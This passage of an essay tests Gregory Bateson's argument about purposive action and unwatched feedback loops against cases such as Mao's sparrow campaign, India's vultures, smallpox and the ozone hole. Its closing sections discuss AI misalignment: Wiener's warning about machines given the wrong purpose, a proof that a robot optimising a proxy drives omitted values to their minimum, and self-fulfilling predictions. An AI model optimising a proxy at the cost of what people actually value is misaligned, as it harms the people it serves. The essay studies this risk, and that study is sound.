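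The other findings fit the explanation. Harvests in the two groups had not been diverging in that direction before 1958, and harvests recovered after the killing stopped. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, increased in the sparrow-friendly counties. However, Frank and colleagues had no direct records of insect numbers, and the killing coincided with the Great Leap Forward, when the government was changing almost everything about farming at once. They controlled for several of its other policies and found much the same result, but could not control for all of them.

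Scaling up nationally, they attributed 19.6% of the crop lost in the famine of 1959–61, and nearly two million deaths, to the loss of the sparrows. These totals are less secure than the comparison between counties because they assume that damage rose linearly with the sparrow score. The figures for deaths are weaker than those for crops. The sparrow-friendly half of the counties had a clear rise in 1960, of about 13 extra deaths per 1,000 people. But when the researchers used the exact score and averaged over 1958–61, the margin of error was larger than the effect.

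Food policy caused much of the death toll. The state took a share of each county's grain, and it raised its demands on the counties well suited to sparrows just as their harvests fell, apparently because it expected them to have more grain. Frank and colleagues doubted that killing the sparrows would have caused so many deaths without that policy.

The biologist Zhu Xi foresaw the campaign's second-order effects, although an article on the research website VoxDev attributes the catastrophe to a failure to foresee them. He opposed the campaign and cited Frederick the Great of Prussia, who had tried to exterminate sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to import birds to replace them. Mao went ahead anyway. In 1960 Vice Premier Tan Zhenlin was still claiming that yields were rising steadily, while local officials were under pressure to report that they had met their targets.

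Bateson's fourth premise, that a planner does not see the return path, therefore describes this case poorly, because a scientist saw it and warned Mao. Mao had the power to disregard the warning, and his officials had reasons not to tell him that the scientist was right. In November 1959 the Academy of Sciences sent Mao a detailed report on the sparrow's diet. He read it and replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests the following March, when hardly any sparrows were left.

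### India's vultures

Indian farmers began giving the painkiller diclofenac to sick cattle in the 1990s, after its patent expired and cheap versions appeared. Nobody knew that it would poison vultures, which died of kidney failure after feeding on the carcasses of treated animals. India lost more than 95% of its most common vultures within about a decade, and scientists did not identify the cause until 2004.

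Vultures had disposed of millions of dead cattle. Without them, the carcasses rotted in fields and near water and fed rats and stray dogs, which carry rabies. *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* (Frank and Sudarshan, 2024) compared districts that had suited vultures with others, much as the sparrow study did, and found that human deaths rose by more than 4% where vultures had thrived. The Week's *How loss of India's vultures might have led to half a million deaths* reports that the study used health records from more than 600 districts, and that the rise implies about 104,000 extra deaths a year between 2000 and 2005.

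Here too the estimate depends on habitat maps, and it would be wrong if something else had harmed the vulture districts at the same time. Frank and Sudarshan also put the damage at $69.4 billion a year, or about $665,000 per death, so the total depends largely on the dollar value assigned to a life.

The farmers' reasoning was sound but incomplete. The drug relieved their cattle's pain, and what happened to the vultures did not affect the cattle. If the harm reached a farmer at all, it was as one more illness in a village where people had always fallen ill, so he might never have connected it to the drug. The authorities then dealt with the carcasses but not the cause. The Week reported that the government made tanneries dispose of them with chemicals, which leached into the water.

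India banned the veterinary use of diclofenac in 2006, but the damage lasts because vultures raise at most one chick a year. *How does the loss of vultures lead to 500,000 people dying* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2024) reported that the government had banned several other painkillers that kill vultures, but shops still sold the banned drugs and vulture numbers remained very low.

### Why people miss consequences

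The American sociologist Robert Merton classified the causes of such failures thirty years before Bateson's lecture, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). He listed ignorance, error, basic values that keep people from considering consequences, and the "imperious immediacy of interest", which is wanting a result too much to consider what else will follow. He added that a public prediction can change behaviour and so prove false. Bateson's account of purpose is close to the immediacy of interest, which was only one item on Merton's list. The vulture deaths came from ignorance, and the farmers would have been just as ignorant if they had cared less about having healthy cattle.

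Merton also warned that it is often hard to know what someone's purpose was, giving the example of a rider who fell off his horse and said he was simply dismounting. He insisted that unforeseen consequences are not always bad. This is a real difficulty for Bateson, who hardly ever mentioned unforeseen benefits, although by his own account planners are ignorant of the good effects as well as the bad.

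### Smallpox

In January 1967, six months before Bateson's London lecture, WHO began an intensified campaign with a very narrow purpose, to eradicate smallpox. The disease infected some 10 to 15 million people that year and killed about two million. The last person to catch it naturally, a hospital cook in Somalia, fell ill in October 1977.

Much of this success was due to luck, because smallpox had traits that made it easier to eradicate. It infected only people, so it could not return from animals. Nearly everyone who caught it got a visible rash, and survivors were immune. The vaccine was also cheap, and its freeze-dried form kept for weeks in the heat.

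The campaign also changed its plan in response to results. It first tried to vaccinate 80% of each country's population. If one case would infect five people when nobody is immune, with 80% immune it infects one, which is just enough to keep the disease going. In late 1966 William Foege, an American doctor working in eastern Nigeria, did not have enough vaccine for everybody, so he looked for cases and vaccinated the people around them. The outbreak died out although much of the population was still unvaccinated. If finding cases quickly means that each one infects only half a person on average, 1,000 cases become 500, then 250, and after ten rounds of infection, or about six months, only one is left.

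The organisers then counted smallpox cases instead of vaccinations. This was the kind of circuit Bateson admired, in which the results of each action shape the next, and it served a very narrow goal.

Eradicating smallpox also did harm. The historian Paul Greenough described in 1995 how vaccinators in South Asia sometimes broke into houses and vaccinated people by force. Smallpox vaccine also protects against mpox, a related virus that animals carry, so fewer and fewer people were immune to mpox after vaccination ended. In parts of the Democratic Republic of Congo, mpox was about twenty times as common in 2006–07 as in the 1980s, though few people would bring back smallpox to reverse that increase.

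### The trouble with chosen examples

The smallpox and sparrow cases are both atypical, since a critic of Bateson would choose smallpox as evidence and a supporter would choose the sparrows. Interventions that work moderately well without remarkable consequences do not get into books. If 20 out of 1,000 plans backfired horribly, a writer could fill several books with them and leave readers thinking that plans usually backfire.

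The economist Albert Hirschman examined this habit in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He found that for two hundred years opponents of reform had relied on three arguments: that a reform will make things worse (perversity), change nothing (futility), or endanger something more valuable (jeopardy). He accepted that reforms sometimes backfire, but objected that people who start from the true idea that consequences are uncertain end up certain that they will be bad. He also pointed out that some side effects are welcome, as when compulsory schooling made it easier for mothers to take paid work.

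Bateson was not a conservative in the usual sense, but he argues from futility about Prohibition and largely from perversity about DDT. Hirschman also found that progressives favour the argument that disaster will follow unless people act at once. Bateson made that argument to the Hawaii senators. Using both kinds of argument was slightly inconsistent, because anyone who thinks that large plans generally go wrong has a reason to be wary of a large plan to change the philosophy of government, education and technology.

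Each argument of this kind needs its own test. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that car safety rules made drivers more reckless, which cancelled the benefit. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states as they brought in seat-belt laws. They found that greater belt use saved lives, with no significant evidence that belted drivers killed more people outside the car. The feedback Peltzman described is plausible, but it seems too weak to matter in this case.

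### Counting every attempt

A better test is to look at every attempt of one kind, famous or not, such as the campaigns to eradicate a human disease worldwide. Of seven such campaigns, only the one against smallpox has succeeded. Those against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria failed, and those against polio and guinea worm are unfinished. The yellow fever campaign supports the idea that hidden circuits spoil plans, since it failed after doctors found that monkeys carry the virus. Human cases of guinea worm fell from an estimated 3.5 million a year in 1986 to 15 in 2024, but the worm has been found in large numbers of dogs in Chad. Yet most of the campaigns that missed their goal did not backfire. They greatly reduced the disease for a time, and several did so permanently in many countries.

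The best large sample comes from biological control, in which people release one species to eat another, as Koebele did with the vedalia beetle. Entomologists have kept records of these releases since the nineteenth century. In 2016 Matthew Cock and colleagues analysed 6,158 introductions of insects against insect pests up to 2010. About a third of the introduced populations, 2,007, became established, and 620, or 10% of all introductions, brought the pest under satisfactory control. Many introductions targeted the same pests, and 172 of the 588 target species, or 29%, came under control in at least one place.

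Out of every 100 introductions, 67 died out, 23 survived without doing enough good, and 10 succeeded. Interfering with nature in this way usually had little effect.

Recorded harm was even rarer. In a 2000 review, Lynch and Thomas found reported effects on other species for fewer than 2% of insect introductions. Suckling and Sforza reported in 2014 that, of 512 insects and other agents released against weeds, more than 99% had no known significant effect on other plants, though some badly damaged a few cacti and thistles.

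These rates of harm are probably too low, because hardly anyone looked for harm. In 1906 Americans introduced a European fly to attack the gypsy moth. Nearly a century passed before George Boettner and colleagues put out caterpillars of native silk moths in Massachusetts and found that the fly killed most of them. The sample also favours careful planners. An entomologist who imports a beetle is already thinking about what eats what, and since the later twentieth century many countries have required tests on other species before a release, whereas Mao's sparrow campaign had no such checks.

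The sample therefore counts against Bateson's strong claim that purposive action is necessarily destructive, but it gives little reason to ignore him. These people understood that they were dealing with a circuit and were trying to add a link to it. They failed to get what they wanted nine times out of ten. They rarely did serious harm, but when they did, they usually could not undo it.

Hawaii already had an example when Bateson testified there. In 1955 officials had brought in a predatory snail from Florida, the rosy wolfsnail, to eat the giant African snail, which was damaging crops. It did not control the African snail, but it ate the islands' native tree snails, many of which are now extinct. DDT slowly disappeared after the United States stopped spraying it, but wolfsnails breed. Conservationists now build fences around patches of forest to keep the wolfsnails away from the remaining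 tree snails.

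## What does technology add to the partial view?

People can do lasting damage without advanced technology, as officials did when they brought the rosy wolfsnail to Hawaii with little more than some boxes of live snails. But Bateson thought technology makes a mistaken view of the world more dangerous. In *Pathologies of Epistemology*, he wrote that false premises work only up to a certain limit. Struggle may be good for the soul, he said, until winning becomes easy. Once people have technology effective enough to act on their errors and "create havoc in the world", the error is lethal.

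A man with only a bucket can believe all his life that a lake can absorb any amount of waste. Bateson's example was Lake Erie, where cities and factories acted on the same belief with pipes and produced what he called a slimy green mess.

### Why now?

In paragraphs 16 to 18 of the 1968 conference paper, Bateson listed three circumstances that made an old weakness urgent. One was the human habit of changing the environment instead of oneself. He wrote that most adaptations in evolution have been changes within the organism, though some animals move to a better place and a few make small environments, such as nests. People build cities and make special environments for the species they use, such as fields of corn and batteries of fowl.

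Bateson didn't explain in that passage why this is dangerous, but a field with one kind of plant has lost most of the circuits that keep the species of an oak wood in check. In 1970 about 85% of American corn carried the same genetic trait, which spared seed companies from removing the plants' male flowers by hand. The trait also made the corn vulnerable to a fungus, which destroyed about 15% of that year's crop. The seed companies went back to other lines, and within two years the danger had mostly passed.

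Bateson also pointed to the growing power of purposive consciousness over the environment, the sixth premise of his argument. He thought that people could now wreck themselves and their surroundings "with the very best of conscious intentions". He gave no unit for this "power ratio", but explosive energy can serve as one for weapons. Ord (2020) points out in *The Precipice* that the bomb dropped on Hiroshima did the damage of thousands of earlier bombs, and that within a decade a single thermonuclear bomb held more energy than every explosive used in the Second World War. Bombs are an extreme case, since few technologies have grown in power as fast.

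Bateson's remaining circumstance was the rise of companies, parties, unions and nations that pursue their own growth and have something like the legal status of persons. He called them "aggregates of parts of persons". In his example, when Mr. Smith enters the boardroom, his colleagues expect him to think only about the company's purposes. Bateson was glad that nobody can do this completely, so some decisions still come from "wider and wiser parts of the mind".

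This point is better made about purposes than about the unconscious, which Bateson himself didn't think saw everything. Suppose Mr. Smith fishes at weekends in the river below the company's factory. He would notice dead fish while fishing, but his job as a director is to watch earnings. When he sets aside his other purposes at work, the company loses what they would have led him to notice.

But the company can hire somebody to test the river every day, which Mr. Smith would never do by himself. Large companies also existed before the last hundred years, since European merchants were running them across oceans in the seventeenth century. Bateson gave no evidence that boards decide less wisely than the same people would at home.

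### Three root causes

In his 1970 testimony to the Hawaii senators, Bateson traced all the threats to human survival to technological progress, population increase and errors in Western thinking. He believed that destruction required all three, so correcting any one of them would save the world. He admitted that this was optimistic.

But in his diagram each cause also feeds its own growth, which makes the optimism harder to justify. If people corrected their ideas but population and technology kept growing, the damage would stop only if mistaken ideas were necessary for it. A cheap painkiller and ignorance of what it did to birds were enough for Indian farmers to poison the vultures, without any false philosophy of nature.

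Bateson thought that nobody could prevent further technological progress, though people might steer it, and he had no solution for population growth. He therefore saw attitudes to the environment as the only possible place to start. Population growth, however, was already slowing.

Bateson had reason to worry about attitudes because he thought technology affected them too. In the London lecture, he said that learning to make trains and other machines had enormously increased scientific arrogance, and that Western people came to see themselves as having complete power over a universe made of physics and chemistry. On this account, technology makes people who see only part of a circuit more powerful, and its successes make them surer that they have seen everything.

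### Reach and tracking

Bateson's claim is hard to test as he stated it because nobody can measure the power of consciousness against the power of the environment. It is easier to test if we count variables. We can define an actor's reach as the number of variables its actions change, and its tracking as the number of those variables that it watches and would respond to. The claim then becomes that harm grows with the number of variables an actor changes but does not track, and that technology increases reach faster than tracking. This is a reconstruction, and Bateson never put it this way.

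Suppose a farmer with a hoe changes 20 things in and around his field and watches 10 of them. With a sprayer he changes 200. If he watches 100 of those, he still watches half, but the number he leaves unwatched rises from 10 to 100. To keep that number at 10, he would have to watch 190.

Counting variables is crude, because some matter far more than others and some can change a great deal without harm. In *Ecology and Flexibility in Urban Civilization*, written for a 1970 conference with New York City planners, Bateson borrowed the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby's idea that every variable in a living system has upper and lower limits of tolerance, beyond which the system suffers discomfort, illness and finally death. So the force of an action matters as well as its reach, since a more forceful action is more likely to push an unwatched variable past its limit.

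### Spraying harder

The model of insects and birds lets us increase the force without changing what the farmer tracks. He still counts only insects, but he keeps buying stronger versions of the spray that kills both species. If the spray kills at a monthly rate q, the field averages 500 + 1,000q insects and 100 − 100q birds, as long as q is below 1.

| Killing rate (q) | Average insects | Average birds |
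|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 800 | 70 |
| 0.6 | 1,100 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 1,400 | 10 |
| Above 1 | Die out | Die out |

Every increase in spraying up to 1 gives the farmer more insects. Above 1, the spray kills insects faster than they can multiply, even without birds. The insects then die out, as the farmer wanted, but so do the birds that used to regulate them.

He then has to keep spraying indefinitely. Suppose he starts with 500 insects and 100 birds and sprays at a rate of 1.2. The last bird is gone after about three months, and about 20 insects are left after a year. If he stops then, the insects nearly triple every month. They pass 500 in a little over three months and keep increasing because no birds are left to eat them.

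The averages in the table also make the strong sprays look better than they would be, because the equations allow a hundredth of a bird to survive and breed. If the farmer goes straight from no spray to a rate of 0.9, the number of birds falls below one after about four months. In a real field there would then be no birds, and the insects would increase by about 10% a month in spite of the spray. They would still stay below 500 for about nine months, whereas with the weaker spray, at 0.3, they were back above 500 soon after the second month. The stronger spray therefore appears to work for longer before it fails.

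This complicates Bateson's rule that false premises work up to a certain limit. The farmer believes that more spray means fewer insects. In the long run, that is false below a rate of 1 and true above it. His success lasts only if the insects can't come back. Smallpox had nowhere to come back from once people stopped catching it, but insects can fly in from the next farm.

Better technology can also limit what an actor affects. A chemical that kills only insects leaves their average at 500 at any rate below 1, so at 0.9 the farmer has 900 fewer insects than with the cruder spray, though the birds still go hungry. A chemist can design such a chemical only by learning how insects and birds differ, so this kind of progress requires knowing more about the field.

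### The ozone hole

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a good historical test of whether technology extends our reach faster than our ability to track its effects. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors developed them as refrigerants, starting in 1928, to replace gases that could poison people or catch fire. CFCs do neither, and they passed every check the chemists thought to make. But because the gases are so stable, they last for decades and drift up to the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light.

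In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that strong sunlight in the stratosphere breaks apart chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) molecules and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way. By then, people had spent more than forty years changing a variable that nobody was tracking.

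They found out through instruments. In the early 1970s the English chemist James Lovelock used a sensitive detector he had invented to find CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, although he saw no hazard in them. In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station had fallen by about a third, far more than anyone had predicted. Pawan Bhartia, who worked on NASA's satellite measurements of ozone, later called the discovery a "Black Swan", using Nassim Taleb's term to mean a very improbable and surprising event with a major effect (Bhartia 2018).

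NASA's software marked the low ozone readings as doubtful but kept them, contrary to a popular story that NASA missed the hole because the software threw them away. NASA's team noticed when the number of marked readings jumped in October 1983. According to RealClimate (2017), a blog by climate scientists, the team first suspected a faulty sensor. They checked the satellite against the only Antarctic readings then public, which came from the South Pole and showed about 300 units of ozone, far more than the satellite did. The British readings, which would have supported the satellite, were not public.

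Bateson's account of organisations fits this episode quite well. One organisation had a long record from the ground and another had a view of the whole continent, but neither had the other's evidence. Yet no individual would have measured ozone at the same Antarctic station every year from the 1950s to the 1980s. An organisation with the narrow purpose of taking measurements did so, starting long before anyone knew there was something to find.

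Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later strengthened it to phase out CFCs. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) reported that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was one of the weakest in over two decades. At its worst, the Antarctic was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. In The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), government scientists blamed an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds around Antarctica. They said the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak, and they expect it to recover by the 2070s.

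Data from two successive years would therefore support opposite conclusions about whether the treaty is working, and only a long record can settle the question. But the WMO has warned that the ability to track ozone recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

Industry replaced the old gases with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't damage the ozone layer. But some of them trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide, as Wang (2026) explained in *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Governments therefore amended the protocol in Kigali in 2016 to cut those gases too. Bateson described this kind of spreading change, but here people were watching the next variable and acted on what they saw.

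The ozone case refutes the claim that technology adds no wisdom, even in Bateson's sense. It also supports his worry about timing. The Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry might have built its refrigerants around bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. This could have caused a severe ozone hole all over the world in the 1970s, before anyone was prepared for it. He concluded that humanity had been extremely lucky.

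### Seeing a circuit and acting on it

Computers can reveal circuits that nobody could trace unaided. In May 1967, two months before Bateson's London lecture, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald published a computer model of the atmosphere. They calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide would warm the Earth's surface by about 1.3°C if the amount of water vapour in the air stayed the same. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat and warms the air further. When they included that circuit, the warming came to about 2.4°C.

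Bateson thought that technology could help as well as harm. In *Ecology and Flexibility*, he wrote that a high civilisation should have whatever gadgets it needs to promote, maintain and even increase wisdom, and that these might well include computers. He opposed a return to hunter-gatherer life because people would lose the wisdom that had prompted it. He also wanted people to live on the energy that arrives from the sun, and thought this would require great technical advances.

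Climate change is harder for Bateson to explain than the loss of the ozone layer. Since 1967 scientists have learned much about the circuits that control the climate, yet yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have roughly tripled. The harm comes from a variable that people track very carefully, so untracked variables cannot be the whole explanation. A few companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes, but nearly everybody burns fossil fuel, and each person who gives it up bears the cost while the whole world shares the benefit. People who know all this may still carry on, like Bateson's diver who ignores the signs of too much carbon dioxide.

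### Has power outrun wisdom?

Guddemi complained in 2010 that people had paid little attention to Bateson's analysis, but a broader version of Bateson's worry became well known. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in 1994 that "we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". Ord, an Oxford philosopher, quoted Sagan when he argued that the problem is "not so much an excess of technology as a lack of wisdom". Ord estimated the risk of human extinction, or of a collapse that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at about one in a hundred for the twentieth century and one in six for this one.

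Ord used "wisdom" to mean maturity, coordination and foresight, which is much broader than an awareness of circuits. His estimates are judgements, as he acknowledged, because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate. He also presented evidence that some kinds of wisdom have grown. Over the last two centuries, more people have come to recognise the rights of women, children, foreigners and minorities, and over the last sixty years many have extended moral concern to animals and the environment. This is the change in attitudes that Bateson hoped for in 1970, though it has been slow and incomplete.

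David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* that a higher risk is not always more important to reduce, though people usually assume it is (Vanderbilt University, *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it*, 2023). Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend has a 64% chance of surviving it, and good reason to improve the odds. Someone who faces the same chance every day for a year will almost certainly die even if she eliminates today's risk. Similarly, if existential risk stays at Ord's estimate of one in six per century, humanity has only about a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries. Reducing this century's risk is enormously valuable only if the risk will soon fall a long way and stay low.

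Sagan and Ord expected wisdom to reduce the risk, but Thorstad thought they said too little about what becoming wise means, why anyone should expect it to happen, and how it would reduce the risk by so much. He considered whether greater unity among nations would be enough. A country with 5% of the world's people already bears 5% of the loss if everyone dies, so a united humanity would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent it. Thorstad thought a much larger change was necessary.

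His objection doesn't affect the narrower claim that power is ahead of wisdom now. Bateson's version of that claim is more definite than Sagan's, because we can ask which variables the people in charge of a particular decision could change and which they were watching. Ord's account of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 makes this easy. American leaders assumed that Soviet forces would respond to a conventional attack on Cuba with conventional weapons. They didn't know that there were 158 Soviet nuclear warheads on the island, more than 90 of them for battlefield use against an invasion. Nikita Khrushchev could not control his own troops, who shot down an American spy plane against his orders. Ord put the chance that the crisis would have become a nuclear war at between 10 and 50%.

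During the Cuban missile crisis, a message between Kennedy and Khrushchev could take many hours to arrive. The following year, their governments set up a direct teleprinter line between Washington and Moscow.

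## Does the argument hold for artificial optimizers?

In *From Versailles to Cybernetics*, a 1966 lecture, Bateson complained that the state departments of several nations were using computers and game theory, the mathematics of choosing moves against a rival, to decide policy. He said officials worked out what the rules of the international game seemed to be, entered each nation's strength, weapons and grievances, and asked the computer for the move that was least likely to lose.

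Bateson objected that people who follow the computer's advice support the rules they fed into it. If the other side does the same, the rules become more and more rigid, but he thought the rules were what needed changing.

Bateson gave no worked example, but suppose two governments each tell their program that the other will exploit any weakness. Each program recommends more missiles. Each government then sees its rival building missiles and concludes that its program was right. Each program treats the rival's behaviour as given and leaves out how its own recommendations helped produce it, so it models only part of a self-reinforcing feedback circuit.

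Bateson claimed only that there was "some temptation to obey" the computer, because a person who follows it is a little less responsible than one who makes up his own mind. He named no government or program, and he offered no evidence that any statesman had obeyed a computer.

In 1969 Bateson argued that a computer does not think, because thinking involves trial and error, and the man, the computer and the environment carry that out together. He allowed that a computer that controls its own temperature does some simple thinking about its temperature.

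Some computers of the time, such as the one aboard Apollo 11, already read sensors and acted on the readings directly, but a computer that advised officials relied on people to carry information between it and the world. A coding agent today is a language model that can run commands. It writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, often with nobody watching. By Bateson's test, it does some thinking about the program. But it gets no feedback from the person who has to maintain that program two years later, so the circuit it closes is small.

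Some researchers now study AI as part of a larger system, as Bateson recommended. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, evaluates AI as a set of loops between machines, societies and people. She reports that in 2022 Google's model LaMDA gave different answers about the importance of family when she changed only small words in the question. The test results therefore depended partly on the questioner.

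### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener published his own warning, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), six years before Bateson's lecture. He disputed the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. Some programs of the time learned to play checkers from their own games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat their programmers with tactics the programmers had not foreseen.

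Wiener thought it quite possible that armies would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Armies would have to train such a machine on war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and still lose everything the country cared about, including the country's survival.

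Wiener concluded that people who cannot step in once a machine has started had better be sure its purpose is the one they really desire, "not merely a colorful imitation of it". An off switch is not enough, because someone has to know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he gets no signals about his body's position.

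His example was a bottle factory that a program runs for maximum production. The owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. If the factory makes 1,000 bottles a day and sells 600, it has 72,000 unsold bottles after 180 days. If a better machine makes 10,000 a day and sales stay the same, the same delay leaves nearly 1.7 million, over twenty times as many, though the owner is no more ignorant than before.

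Wiener feared that people would give a machine the wrong purpose. Bateson thought that even a purpose people really hold does damage when they pursue it while seeing only part of a feedback circuit. For example, the farmer in the earlier model really does want fewer insects.

This difference is hard to maintain. Wiener retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. One reader may say that he made the wrong wish because he left out his son, and another that his wish was sensible but was granted in a terrible way. If he could have listed everything he would mind losing, and the magic had respected the list, meeting Wiener's condition would also have addressed Bateson's worry. Bateson's second premise implies that nobody can write that list, since a conscious mind contains only a small part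 of what matters to a person.

### What a proxy leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), the Berkeley computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell described a world with several attributes that a person cares about. More of each is better, but a constraint limits their total. The person tells a robot about only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to score higher on those.

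They proved that if this process settles down, every attribute the person left out ends at its lowest possible value. This is because, while an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can reduce it a little and use the freed resources to improve an attribute that counts, which raises its score.

A two-item budget shows how this affects the person. Suppose there are 100 units to divide between x and y, and the true value of a division is √x + √y, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The robot's score is x alone.

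| x | y | Robot's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 25 | 13.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 75 | 25 | 75 | 13.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

The robot's score rises throughout. True value rises at first, because there was too little x at the start, then falls back to its starting level and keeps falling. Moving the last unit from y to x adds about 0.05 and subtracts 1. Someone who judged the robot on its first 25 units would be pleased with it, like the farmer who counts his insects after four weeks.

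In the budget example, the damage is limited because y cannot go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out the two conditions needed for unlimited damage. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which generally holds when extra amounts of each thing are worth less and less. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far. If y could keep falling below zero, like an overdrawn bank balance, and each further unit lost hurt more than the last, the robot would eventually push the person's welfare below any given level.

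The omissions also depend on how easily things can be measured. The paper's example is a website that chooses what to show its users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and variety are hard, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers reward the system for revenue and quality. This resembles Bateson's third premise, except that ease of measurement determines what is selected. In the example, though, the total value eventually fell below its starting point whichever two of the four attributes the designers picked.

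### Two ways to limit the damage

One remedy is to forbid the robot to change anything it was not told about. Then any gain in its score is a real gain. In the budget, this rule blocks every transfer from y to x, so it helps only when some money is unspent. With 10 units in x, 75 in y and 15 left over, the robot can raise x to 25, which increases true value from 11.8 to 13.7. The rule is hard to carry out because the robot would have to avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down.

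The other remedy is for the person to keep changing the robot's instructions. This fails if the robot can be wasteful, because it could ruin y for a tiny gain in x, and the only safe response would be to switch it off at once. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assumed that the robot reduces y only as far as it needs to in order to raise x. The person should then reward whatever currently matters most per unit of resources. When x is 25, another unit of x adds about 0.10 and losing a unit of y subtracts about 0.06, so the person should reward x. When x reaches 50, the two amounts are equal and the person should stop the robot.

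This works only if the robot is slow enough. If it can move 60 units between checks, x jumps from 25 to 85 and the true value is 13.1, less than at the start. Wiener made the same point about the bottle factory.

With both remedies, the robot would in theory reach the best possible state. But at every check, the person has to know every attribute that matters and how much each one matters at that point. Bateson would have said that people lack this knowledge. They can leave something out of the instructions because they forgot it, or because they have never noticed that they depend on it.

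The theorem also assumes that everything people care about competes for the same fixed resources, which is often untrue. Ending smallpox saved money as well as lives, and a budget of 100 that grew to 110 would leave more for y. NeurIPS's published summary of the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) was favourable but included a concern about how well the results apply to real settings.

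### Predictions that change what they predict

In the budget, the robot takes from y, but the loss of y has no effect on x. The theorem describes variables that an optimizer changes without tracking them, whereas Bateson worried specifically about how such changes feed back.

The closest formal work on that concerns prediction. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave the example of a bank that estimates a loan applicant's chance of default. If the estimate is high, the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. They called such predictions "performative" because making them changes the outcome.

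They analyzed a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Their formula fits the bank quite well, though the default rates in this example are higher than any real bank would tolerate. Suppose half the applicants are risky and half are safe, and 70% of the risky and 30% of the safe would default if nobody scored them. The bank predicts a default rate of (50 + s)% for the risky and (50 − s)% for the safe. Each point of s raises the real rate for the risky by 0.2 points and lowers it for the safe by 0.2 points.

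The bank begins with old data and sets s at 20, so it predicts that 70% of the risky applicants will default. Because it now charges them more, 74% default. It retrains its model on the new figures and predicts 74%, but 74.8% default. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 75%, where 50 + s equals 70 + 0.2s.

At that point the bank's forecasts are exactly right, so its staff have no reason to look for a return path, even though the forecasts themselves cause five percentage points of the default rate among risky customers. The returning insects at least showed the farmer that something had gone wrong, but here the circuit removes the forecast errors that could have revealed it.

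Retraining settles because the circuit is weak. Each round leaves a fifth of the gap, which shrinks from 5 points to 1 to 0.2, as in the governor with a well-chosen correction. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the world does not react too strongly to changes in the model and the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved. Without these conditions, it can fail to settle.

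*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to a wide class of methods. It reports that a learning algorithm reaches this kind of stable point whenever its average disadvantage, compared with the best single model in hindsight, shrinks towards zero. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape events and still make forecasts that no efficient test can distinguish from the real outcomes. Accurate forecasts are therefore poor evidence that a system isn't influencing the events it predicts.

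People may also make a prediction for the sake of its return path, meaning its effect on the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of doctors forecasting that someone is likely to fall ill so that they can prevent the illness. If they succeed, the forecast turns out false. A hospital that judged its software only by accuracy would therefore count each prevented illness as an error.

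### Where the idea came from

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalised the damage that Bateson expected from a partial view, but there is no sign that they took the idea from him, and their 36 references include neither Bateson nor Wiener. They began with King Midas, who starved because everything he touched turned to gold. They also drew on economics, including work on contracts that cannot cover every eventuality and Steven Kerr's 1975 essay on organisations that reward one thing while hoping for another.

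Wiener's influence on AI safety is easier to trace. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose work Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell did cite, quotes Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into the machine. On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the risks of AI, the post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* pointed out that Wiener's 1960 article overlaps strongly with the forum's themes.

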